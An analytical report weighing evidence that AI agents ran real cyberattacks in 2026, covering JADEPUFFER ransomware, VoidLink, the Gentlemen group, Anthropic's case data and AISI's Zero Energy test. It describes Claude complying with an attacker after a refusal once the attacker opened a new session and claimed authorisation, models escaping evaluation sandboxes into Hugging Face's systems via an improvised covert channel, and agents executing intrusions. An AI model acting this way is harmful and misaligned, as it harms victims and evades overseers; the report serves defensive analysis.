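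In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, argues that a person was still in charge. He complains that people now use the name JADEPUFFER for the AI and forget the human behind it. He considers the attacker unskilled because they failed to keep the encryption key and did not provide their own payment address. The second point is uncertain, because Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. The address appears as an example in technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin.

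The lost key suggests that nobody was checking the agent's work closely, because an attacker who wanted to be paid would have kept it. Walton may therefore be right that the attacker was an amateur, and Clark may be right that the agent was working largely alone.

The attacker returned to the same Langflow machine in July with a purpose-built encryption program aimed at AI models and training data. It protected its keys so that the attacker could decrypt the files after payment, which corrected the earlier mistake. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) also describes the agent revising its deployment script six times in about five and a half minutes, each time fixing a fault in the previous version. Most revisions took between 20 seconds and about a minute, but the last took almost two and a half minutes, long enough for a person to have helped. Clark attributes the new program to an operator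 investing in reusable tools between campaigns. So a person may have made the longer-term decisions even if the agent made the quick ones.

JADEPUFFER meets the test for an AI-run operation better than the FortiGate campaign or the May theft. Its public record of an AI changing its approach is far more detailed than that of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and it is the best evidence among these cases that AI chose the next technical step. It is also one of the weakest cases for judging how much a person directed it, because nobody can calculate how many commands the AI ran per prompt. In the Mexican breach, investigators could count about five. Sergey Shykevich, Check Point's director of threat intelligence, is fairly cautious in the September release, describing AI as an "almost autonomous" participant in some incidents.

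Check Point was less careful with another case that month. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) says "autonomous agents" mapped a company's network, searched code for passwords, obtained administrator credentials and abused its software-building systems in a ransomware intrusion that took less than ten hours. Unit 42, which investigated the intrusion, credits agents with the mapping and the password search but attributes the later steps to "the actor", which could mean a person, an agent or both. The attacker also tried to plant a backdoor in the company's infrastructure code, but a rule against unapproved changes stopped the attempt. Unit 42's summary gives no example of an agent deciding what to do after such a failure.

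### Evidence that a model made the decision

Commands recorded on a victim's machine can rule out some explanations. An ordinary script is unlikely to respond appropriately to an unexpected result, because its author would have had to foresee that result. If the response also contains new code and arrives within seconds, a person almost certainly did not write it. An investigator needs both signs in the same response to discount both a script and a person. The May theft had quick steps that depended on earlier results, but none of those results was surprising, so a script could have run them. A clever response that takes ten minutes could have come from a person.

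Defenders can create such moments on a decoy machine by planting a message in ordinary language, changing it between visits and recording how and how quickly the intruder responds. Sysdig's planted text may have been such a test. Publishing the details would let other researchers judge the result, although it would also help attackers recognise the decoy. Sysdig's other clues would be more convincing if it tested them on sessions where it already knows whether a person, a script or an agent was at work, and reported the error rate.

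Even a good test on the victim's side cannot rule out that a person approved every step, because a quick "yes" leaves no trace there. It also cannot show whether the idea for a step came from instructions a person wrote earlier. In the Mexican breach, investigators knew about the saved notes behind some of Claude's unprompted actions only because they had the attacker's files. To attribute a decision to a model, an investigator needs the agent's own log, including any human approvals, with timestamps that match the commands on the victim's machine.

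An incident in July 2026 came closer to this standard, though it was not a criminal attack. OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including a communication channel that the agent improvised from public file-sharing and text-posting services. Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly identified the models responsible. OpenAI could help because it was testing its own models, whereas investigators would have no provider to ask if a criminal ran an open model on their own hardware.

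## AI-built tools: VoidLink and the Gentlemen ransomware group

The two cases Check Point investigated itself, the VoidLink software and the Gentlemen ransomware group, mostly concern how attackers prepare and equip themselves. In its July summary, Check Point Research lists AI's work inside live intrusions as its first finding and AI-built malware as its second. The report's introduction mixes the two, placing a sentence about VoidLink between one about AI running exploitation and one about AI as the "primary operator" of government breaches.

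Software written with AI shows how an attacker prepared, but not whether a person or an AI ran the attack. A person could make every decision in an intrusion that uses VoidLink. It is also possible for an agent to run an intrusion with tools that people wrote years ago, as Claude partly did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Check Point Research recognises this difference in the July report's chapter on attacks, writing that an AI-built program "behaves like any other malware at runtime". (The rare exception is malware that queries a model while running.) Its May digest also separates AI's use in "development and planning" from its use in live operations.

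Ordinary automation can also look like AI. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a criminal group's network-mapping tool that chose each task based on the results of the previous one, but only from predefined workflows.

### The VoidLink files

VoidLink is a command-and-control framework, which lets an attacker manage computers after breaking into them. It runs on Linux, which most cloud servers use, and hides deep inside the operating system. More than 30 add-on modules handle tasks such as surveying the victim's cloud systems.

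Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (20 January 2026) explains why analysts first assumed that a team had worked on the tool for months. The code was efficient and well organised, and new components kept appearing as the researchers watched. The developer had also left a folder open to the internet, with source code and detailed plans for three teams over more than 30 weeks. Taken at face value, the plans described a well-funded organisation.

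But the software grew much faster than the schedule allowed. The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025, and a test record from 4 December shows that VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Other files came from TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding tool, which had saved parts of the developer's instructions in Chinese. The researchers concluded that AI had written the plans, including the imaginary teams, and that the developer had then used them as a specification from which AI built and tested the software in stages.

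The evidence that AI wrote most of the code is strong. Over seven days, 88,000 lines comes to about 12,600 a day, far more than one person could type and probably more than one could read carefully. The code also followed the written coding rules very closely. When the researchers gave the leaked specifications to the ordinary version of the same coding tool, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. That test started from finished specifications, so it provides little evidence of how much help AI needed with the design.

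It is less certain that only one person was involved. In January the researchers wrote that a single individual "likely" directed the work, but the July report omits "likely". Two or three people sharing the tool could probably have left similar files. "Under a week" also slightly understates the time, since the plan and the test record are seven days apart and the developer must have given the AI its first instructions before it could write the plan.

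The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase, which the AI later rewrote, and a file that probably contained the basic design. In the method the researchers reconstructed, the developer still had to test the software, fit the parts together and refine the specifications. The researchers compare this role to that of a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what the others should build.

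Neither the January article nor the July report mentions any victims, so Check Point's evidence does not show whether anyone had used VoidLink in an attack. The July report calls such malware "ready for real-world use", which is a judgement about the code rather than about results. The January article describes VoidLink as "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack", but even that overstates what the researchers found, which was only software for carrying out attacks. If an intrusion with VoidLink were discovered, investigators would still have to find out whether a person or an AI was issuing the commands.

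The researchers found nothing in the finished program that revealed AI's role. They learned of it only because the developer was careless. They ask how many other frameworks were built the same way, and there could be many. In the July report, Check Point Research advises analysts to assume by default that AI helped build an attacker's tools. This is sensible advice for defenders, but it isn't evidence that AI-built tools are common.

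### What the Gentlemen used AI for

The Gentlemen sell ransomware as a service. A small core group maintains the file-locking software and supplies it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep 90 percent of any ransom. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) analyses part of a May 2026 leak of the group's internal chats, in which nine accounts were active. A second analysis, Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), covers 3,366 messages from November 2025 to late April 2026 and confirms 66 victims, about 16 percent of those publicly attributed to the group. Several channels are missing from the leak, and the remaining messages could easily omit an affiliate's use of AI agents inside victims' networks.

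The group's administrator, zeta88, wrote that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Emi were the most effective models for his purposes, particularly for coding and technical questions. Another member, qbit, later recommended an unrestricted version of Qwen 3.5. In its July report, Check Point interprets these messages as a search for the commercial tool with the weakest safeguards. This interpretation fits qbit's message better than zeta88's, which was about usefulness.

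Ransom-ISAC also quotes a message from the group that recommends the American models GPT and Claude for help with ransom negotiations. Shykevich told Defense One that criminals tend to try American models first because the answers are better, and turn to Chinese ones when the safeguards stop them.

Most uses of AI in the messages are mundane. The administrator told affiliates to ask an AI how FortiGate firewalls work instead of asking in the chat. One screenshot shows a model explaining how to email every user of Jira, a program companies use to track work. These answers could help during an intrusion, but a person still had to act on them.

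The two analyses differ on whether the group used AI to sort stolen data. Check Point Research found only that members had talked about running a private model to do this, and one admitted, "I have no idea how to do that". But Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists a graphics processor rented for data analysis in April 2026, and its summary says members were already using AI for data analysis and negotiation. Graphics processors can run language models, but attackers also use them to crack passwords. Sophos's profile *GOLD SHERWOOD*, titled with the company's name for the group, says it is unclear how affiliates used AI.

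The best-known example is GLOCKER, the group's management panel. The administrator said he built it in three days with AI, but Check Point Research reports no independent evidence of how long it took. The panel is for running the criminal business, so it is less directly involved in attacking victims' networks than a framework like VoidLink. The administrator warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing" and must be able to guide the AI and correct its code. He was well placed to do both, since he also develops the group's ransomware, runs its servers and takes part in some of the attacks.

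Check Point Research describes the group's way of working as a "human-operated ransomware playbook". Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior*, which analyses 15 intrusions by the group's affiliates, does not mention AI. In one intrusion, the attacker tried three different programs for copying data and kept adjusting which files to include. About 25 minutes passed between the first program and the second, a pace any person could manage. An AI agent might have been involved in some of these intrusions without leaving a recognisable trace, but nothing Sophos describes requires one.

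The July report calls the Gentlemen an "ordinary, mid-tier criminal group" and considers the case useful for that reason. But two months earlier, Check Point Research had ranked them second in published victims among comparable groups in 2026. Sophos later counted 169 new names on their leak site in July, more than any other group's site had that month. The messages therefore show how one of the most active ransomware groups used AI, and are weaker evidence of how ordinary criminals use it.

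### A suspected affiliate with Claude Code

In August 2026, Gambit, the company that documented the Mexican breach, reported that a suspected ransomware operator had used Claude Code inside victims' networks. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises the findings. The attacker used Claude during intrusions into six organisations in late June, and Gambit linked the same person to two earlier compromises. The victims included an Australian energy utility, a financial company and a manufacturer. Gambit attributed the activity, with medium confidence, to a user of the Gentlemen's ransomware.

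Claude wrote and ran commands for reconnaissance and exploitation, and identified useful targets such as file and backup servers. Four episodes give some idea of who decided what.

| Episode | The attacker's part | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding valuable data | Asked which databases mattered most | Ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the client documents |
| Copying data | Asked for backups of databases | Ran the backups on two servers and prepared two copies; later sent one to the attacker's machine and deleted it from the victim's server |
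| A refusal | Started a new session and claimed to have authorisation | Stopped on recognising a live system, then complied in the new session |
| A firewall change at the utility | Unknown | Tried to change the settings, failed, then edited and uploaded the whole configuration, after which the firewall became unreachable |

This is much closer to an AI-run operation than anything in the leaked messages, because Claude was working directly on victims' systems. But in the first two episodes, a person gave Claude a specific task. Claude's ranking of the databases may have strongly influenced what the attacker stole, though the attacker could have ignored it.

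The failed firewall change is better evidence that Claude chose its own next step, because Claude switched methods after the first one did not work. It also suggests why an attacker might want to supervise an agent more closely, since the victim's technicians are likely to investigate an unreachable firewall. Claude also left descriptions and labels in some victims' systems that could have revealed the attack.

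Help Net Security gives no count of prompts or commands, so the level of human direction can't be compared with the five commands per prompt in the Mexican breach. The episodes it describes look broadly similar to that case, with an AI doing much of the technical work for a person who kept giving it tasks.

The case is therefore a reason to reclassify one suspected affiliate, but not the whole group, from AI-assisted towards AI-run. Affiliates choose their own methods, so one of them using Claude Code does not mean the others do. The leaked messages end about two months before these intrusions, so they cannot show whether the practice spread in between. Check Point could not have used Gambit's findings in July. Given the evidence it had, it was right to discuss the Gentlemen under access to AI and tool building rather than live operation.

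This affiliate may not have been alone. In October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reported an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" run by affiliates of the Gentlemen and of INC, another ransomware group. "AI-driven" is vague, though, and could mean anything from scripts written with AI to an agent that chooses its own targets.

### Is the expertise barrier falling?

Finkelstein writes in the July report's introduction that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and everyone else has been shrinking steadily. He calls the material that AI-assisted operations leave behind the clearest evidence of this. But in the section on malware, Check Point Research writes that AI makes a skilled attacker faster and "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs" to use a tool well.

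Both statements can be true, because expertise includes technical knowledge, such as how to write a program or how an unfamiliar product works, and also judgement, such as seeing that a plan is unrealistic or that a program has a serious fault. AI can supply much of the knowledge and still leave a beginner without enough judgement. In that case, AI lowers the barrier but doesn't remove it, and beginners will tend to fail where the work stops being routine.

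VoidLink is weaker evidence that AI is lowering the skill barrier than its prominence in the report suggests. In January, Check Point Research presented it as an example of what AI can do "in the hands of capable developers". By that account, AI replaced the labour of a team but not the knowledge of the person in charge. Apart from the design file and the disciplined way of working, the article offers little direct evidence of how skilled that person was. The quality of the finished software can't establish this, because AI wrote most of it. The Gentlemen's panel is also limited as evidence, because an experienced developer built it.

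FunkSec, a ransomware group that Check Point Research studied in late 2024, is a better example. AI probably helped a relatively inexperienced developer write an encryption tool beyond their own ability. AI also supplied knowledge that the attackers lacked in the live attack on the Mexican water utility and in the FortiGate campaign. But the FortiGate attacker gave up on well-defended networks, and whoever launched the JADEPUFFER ransomware let the agent lose the encryption key. Both attackers probably did more with AI than they could have done alone, but neither could reliably correct the AI's mistakes.

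Check Point Research also argues that criminals can now buy AI in a finished product. Besides the EvilTokens phishing service, the July report describes Bluekit, a phishing kit whose built-in AI assistant makes fake login pages for more than 40 online services. The buyer needs no skill with AI, which lowers the barrier to this kind of fraud. However, criminals were renting out finished tools long before language models. An affiliate of the Gentlemen does not need to know how to write ransomware, whether or not anyone used AI to build it. The barrier is therefore lower partly because of the criminal market rather than AI.

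The report also contains evidence that AI does not make cyberattacks easy for beginners. Check Point Research found that chatbots made for criminals are technically weak and that their users are mostly low-skilled. More serious attackers prefer mainstream models, but they have to get around the models' refusals.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up attacks vary widely. The July report says that AI does in minutes what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days. Gambit's Eyal Sela gave a far smaller estimate for another Russian-speaking gang, which used the AI coding agent Cursor during intrusions between April and May 2026. He thought AI had probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. At that rate, ten hours of work would take roughly seven or eight. Both estimates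 could be right if AI greatly speeds up some tasks but people still spend most of their time on others. Many of the gang's commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions until some worked.

That gang's records also give a more balanced picture of expertise. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* compares the attacker to a junior intruder "with a senior engineer on call". Such an attacker can attempt much harder work than before, but still has to know what to ask and recognize wrong answers.

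A proper test of the barrier would compare what attackers of known ability can do with and without AI. The criminal cases rarely allow this, because investigators usually encounter attackers only after they have started using AI. Investigators may also miss the most skilled users. Check Point Research wrote in its March digest that expert attackers who use AI in a disciplined way leave far fewer traces in open forums.

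VoidLink clearly weakens the case for treating sophisticated software as a sign of a skilled and well-funded group. Analysts have long made that inference, and Check Point's own researchers made it about VoidLink before they found the developer's files. Anthropic reaches a related conclusion about attacks themselves, writing that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well.

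## Which stages of an attack were automated

Check Point's evidence about VoidLink and the Gentlemen mostly concerns the preparation of attacks, but Check Point Research writes that AI plays a role in "nearly every stage" of an attack. Of the uses it lists, malware development has the most examples. Besides VoidLink and FunkSec, they include a Russian-speaking developer whose activity OpenAI shut down and groups linked to Pakistan, Russia and North Korea, all of whom used AI to write malicious code. These additional examples strengthen the evidence that attackers use AI to develop malware, but they aren't evidence of its use in other stages.

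The report also describes ATHR, a platform that sells AI voice agents to criminals. The agents phone people to obtain passwords and one-time codes, with no human caller. If they work as advertised, AI is carrying out part of the initial access, but Check Point Research names no victims.

The report's category of live intrusion support is too broad to show whether AI stole passwords, moved between machines or copied data.

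### Five live attacks, stage by stage

The table below shows who or what did the work at each stage of the five live attacks. "AI executed" means that an AI issued commands that did at least part of the work, even if a person ordered or approved it. "AI assisted" means that people did the work with help from AI. "Not reported" means that no published account establishes who did the work, or whether that stage happened. The table also has a label for ordinary programs, which did most of the early work in two of the attacks.

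| Stage | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | Bissa Scanner | One-hour database theft | FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AI executed | AI executed | Ordinary program | Not reported | Ordinary program |
| Initial access | AI executed | AI executed | Ordinary program | Not reported | Ordinary program |
| Exploitation | AI executed | AI executed | Ordinary program | Not reported | AI assisted |
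| Credential theft | AI executed | AI executed | Ordinary program | AI executed (probably) | Ordinary program |
| Lateral movement | AI executed | AI executed | Not reported | AI executed (probably) | AI assisted |
| Data theft | AI executed | AI executed | Ordinary program | AI executed (probably) | Not reported |
| Follow-on activity | Not reported | Human | AI assisted | Not reported | Not reported |

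Some of these labels are judgement calls. In the Mexican breach, a person probably typed some of the commands at several stages, and Claude's best-documented attempt at lateral movement, at the water utility, failed. In the database theft, there is good evidence of an agent only for the last two minutes, so the earlier stages have no label. VoidLink has no column because Check Point has reported no attack that used it. The Gentlemen have none because their leaked messages rarely connect AI to a specific stage of an intrusion.

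AI executed or assisted with some of the work in every row, so "nearly every stage" is accurate, if slightly understated. Defense One puts it more clearly, reporting that AI has now been used "in some form" at every stage. But the claim doesn't show that any single attacker used AI throughout an attack, because it would also be true if seven unrelated attackers had each used AI for a different stage.

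No column reads "AI executed" for every stage, so none shows that AI ran an entire attack. The GTG-1002 and Mexican columns come close, with six of the seven stages each. But both describe campaigns against many organisations, so the evidence for reconnaissance may come from one victim and the evidence for data theft from another. At most of GTG-1002's targets, the attack got no further than the attempt to break in.

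The table also doesn't show who decided to move from one stage to the next. In GTG-1002, AI carried out both reconnaissance and exploitation, but a person approved the move between them. An attacker could have AI execute all seven stages and still decide after each one whether to continue.

In the Bissa and FortiGate campaigns, the attackers used conventional programs to try the same flaw or the same passwords on thousands of machines, probably because the work was repetitive. It requires no judgement, and a conventional program does it faster and more cheaply than a language model. The FortiGate attacker used AI for help with individual victims' networks, which all differ.

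Follow-on activity has the weakest evidence of AI involvement. In the Mexican breach, SOCRadar credits the attacker, not a model, with building the service that forged tax certificates. In the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack, which came to light too late for Check Point's report, an agent encrypted the victim's data and left the ransom note. But nobody knows where the agent got the password for its main target, so the evidence for that attack is incomplete at an early stage.

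### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Citing Anthropic, Check Point Research says attackers are using AI less for initial access and more "to do the work itself once inside". The figures behind this claim come from the analysis by Guru and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2026. The analysis uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement.

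The sample is 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch. It may not be typical even of banned accounts, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

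Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics. Like Check Point's "nearly every stage", this describes a whole group of attackers, and the individual uses were very uneven.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, in any way | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

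Only 8.7 percent of observations fell under lateral movement, exfiltration (getting data out), privilege escalation (gaining fuller control of a system) or impact (damage such as encrypting files). Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly in the early stages and less when adapting to a live network. They add that this pattern "remained stable" over the year.

The evidence for a shift is some fairly small changes between the first and second halves of the year. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts a system has) rose 8.9 percent, and automated exfiltration rose 6.2 percent. Phishing fell 8.6 percent, and the development of malware and other capabilities fell 12 percent. Guru and colleagues call this "a subtle directional shift" and give no margin of error.

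Later descriptions make the shift sound larger. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, drops the word "subtle" and describes a move from initial access towards activity inside the victim's systems. Check Point Research's version could give the impression that most AI use now happens there. The figures support a modest increase in post-compromise use, from a low level, and the main decline appears to have been in building tools, which comes before initial access.

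Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. Scores could also rise even if attackers kept using AI at the same stages.

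The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This fits the view that attackers who use AI inside a victim's network are more dangerous. However, the scoring also rates individual techniques, so the difference may partly result from how the researchers built the score.

The analysis is less useful for separating AI-run from AI-assisted attacks. Eighty percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself, but the most common activity was developing malware and other tools. The catalogue has no entry for an AI choosing the next step or linking one stage to another, so the observations cannot directly show how often either happened. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add such entries.

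The number of stages in which an attacker used AI is a poor guide to how much of the attack was automated, since an attacker who asks a chatbot thirty separate questions might cover as many stages as one who automates them. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, with 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the software that let Claude carry out many stages in sequence.

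### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes individual operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not evidence of a general trend, but they show more clearly what AI did at each stage.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic associates with Midnight Blizzard, which public reporting links to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI compiled target lists, set up and ran phishing campaigns, issued commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials, moved through networks and extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected.

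In this case, AI did work at nearly every stage up to data theft, including initial access, which AI use was supposedly shifting away from. But Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision. In the same report, Anthropic also cites the group's scheduled jobs, which copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Those jobs could be ordinary automation that repeats a fixed task, rather than an AI making decisions.

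GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, an extortion group. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning tool to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. As in the FortiGate campaign, the attackers gained much of their initial access with ordinary software. They used AI mainly after that. After a breach at one software company, they took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of its corporate customers. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all of this work.

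The attackers often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets. The AI then examined the systems, wrote and ran scripts, and repeated these steps until it finished. Anthropic writes that the attackers often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. These intrusions fit the definition of an AI-run operation well, though Anthropic publishes no counts of prompts or commands to compare with those from the Mexican breach.

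GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used AI in much the same way once the group had access to a network. The AI found other machines, collected credentials and used them to reach the next machine. Only 54 of the 832 accounts in the earlier analysis had used AI to attempt this kind of lateral movement.

People generally kept control of the first and last stages of these operations, choosing the targets and making money from what they had stolen. Anthropic also found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. The number of stages that AI executes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack does.

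### From disclosure to exploit

Vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software, should be considered separately because it can happen without any attack. Defenders look for flaws to fix them. An attacker may find a flaw months before using it, or sell it.

Check Point Research claims that attackers can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours. This would give organisations less time to install a fix before attackers can use the flaw. The claim is plausible, given how well current models write code, but in the passage making it, Check Point gives no measured times and names no attacker who has done this.

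Check Point Research's main example of an attack is the first AI-assisted zero-day exploit built for mass exploitation, for which it cites Google's threat intelligence group. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix, so this example isn't evidence of how quickly attackers act after a flaw is disclosed. The description also leaves open whether anyone used the exploit on a mass scale and how much the AI contributed.

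Anthropic's September report describes a clearer case of a new flaw being used in live attacks. A French-speaking hacktivist, tracked as GTG-50029, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked against at least four victims' sites. The group GTG-10007 had a larger research programme, in which one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory, but Anthropic does not report that the group used them against a victim.

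Governments have responded to the possibility of faster attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix some of the highest-risk flaws within three days of disclosure. Defense One reported that less urgent flaws have deadlines of up to 60 days, and that CISA said the change was part of its response to AI services that help attackers find and exploit weaknesses. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity authority, advised organisations to contain and patch flaws in their most critical and internet-facing systems within 12 hours of discovery.

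These deadlines show that officials take the threat seriously, but not how fast attackers are. They would be too long if Check Point's claim were generally true, because an attacker with a working exploit after six hours would have another 66 hours before CISA's shortest deadline. Shykevich told Defense One that organisations should ideally fix flaws within several hours, but conceded that this would be next to impossible.

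By early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the faster discovery of software flaws, although the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This suggests that AI was helping attackers exploit familiar weaknesses more than it was giving them new ones.

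The Mexican and FortiGate attackers also relied on known weaknesses, so neither needed to beat defenders to a new patch.

### What Claude Mythos shows

Check Point Research uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as its case study on the patch window. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. In the first month, the model found more than 10,000 serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. It also produced a working exploit on the first attempt in about 83 percent of cases, though Check Point Research does not say which cases this percentage covers.

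The Mythos results show what a model can do, but nobody was attacked. The malicious cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no use of Mythos in them. The Mythos results are a reason to expect faster attacks if criminals get a comparable model, but they are not evidence for Check Point's statement that AI has already moved to running attacks.

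During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). These incidents show that models can get into live systems, but no criminal was directing the models.

### Zero Energy and the gap between tests and attacks

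The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether AI can attack a simulated company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step intrusion into one such network, called The Last Ones. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for the models to find.

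AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

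| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

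The conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. No defenders were trying to detect the intruder and shut it out, and AISI reports that a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. The testers also gave the models a target, and the models did not have to make money from the result. In Anthropic's cases, people usually chose the targets and made the money themselves.

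The lack of active defenders may matter a lot. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems but hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52 percent for evasion compared with 51 percent. Irregular also found that the newer model could not compromise fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because even a well-defended company network can have one weak machine.

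Even so, the test showed a single system getting from its first foothold to its goal without a person directing it, and the stage table has no example of that. In the Mexican breach, the attacker typed about one prompt for every five commands, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours on a harder network with no prompts from a person. The observed attacks therefore probably understate what AI could do by December 2026, especially as many of them used models that were then up to a year old.

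The test can't confirm Check Point's claim in retrospect. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the week before Check Point published its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in widely used systems but had clear limitations in orchestration. Orchestration, the coordination of many steps, is the ability an AI most needs to run an attack from one stage to the next. The paper also found that the model performed worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period.

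How soon attackers will have this ability depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's monitoring. In AISI's 2025 tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber capability. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

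## How common AI-run attacks are, and what Check Point can measure

Tests such as Zero Energy show what AI can do in an attack, but not how often attackers use it that way. Check Point seems well placed to find out, because its products send back telemetry (measurements from customers' systems). Its July press release describes the report as "grounded in real incidents, telemetry, and case studies" and lists several of these measurements below the claim that AI now operates attacks (Check Point, 2026). None of them counts attacks run by AI, though a reader could easily take them as support for that claim.

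### What the telemetry counts

The most dramatic figure is for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will obey them. Check Point Research found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of everything observed, which implies a March rate of about 0.2 percent. Detection rates for short malicious prompts stayed roughly level.

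AI is the target of these attacks, and whoever planted the text may not have used AI. A detection shows only that someone attempted an attack. Check Point Research cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. Some came from marketers and publishers rather than criminals, for example to make an AI describe a product more favourably. It also cites other research that confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys.

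The increase may also partly reflect a change in what companies' AI systems read. Check Point Research points out that AI agents now read more web pages and documents, where people hide such instructions. More attackers, more reading and a better detector could all raise the rate, and five months of data cannot separate their effects. A successful injection could make a company's own agent act against the company, which would be relevant to Check Point's claim, but the telemetry does not show how often that happened.

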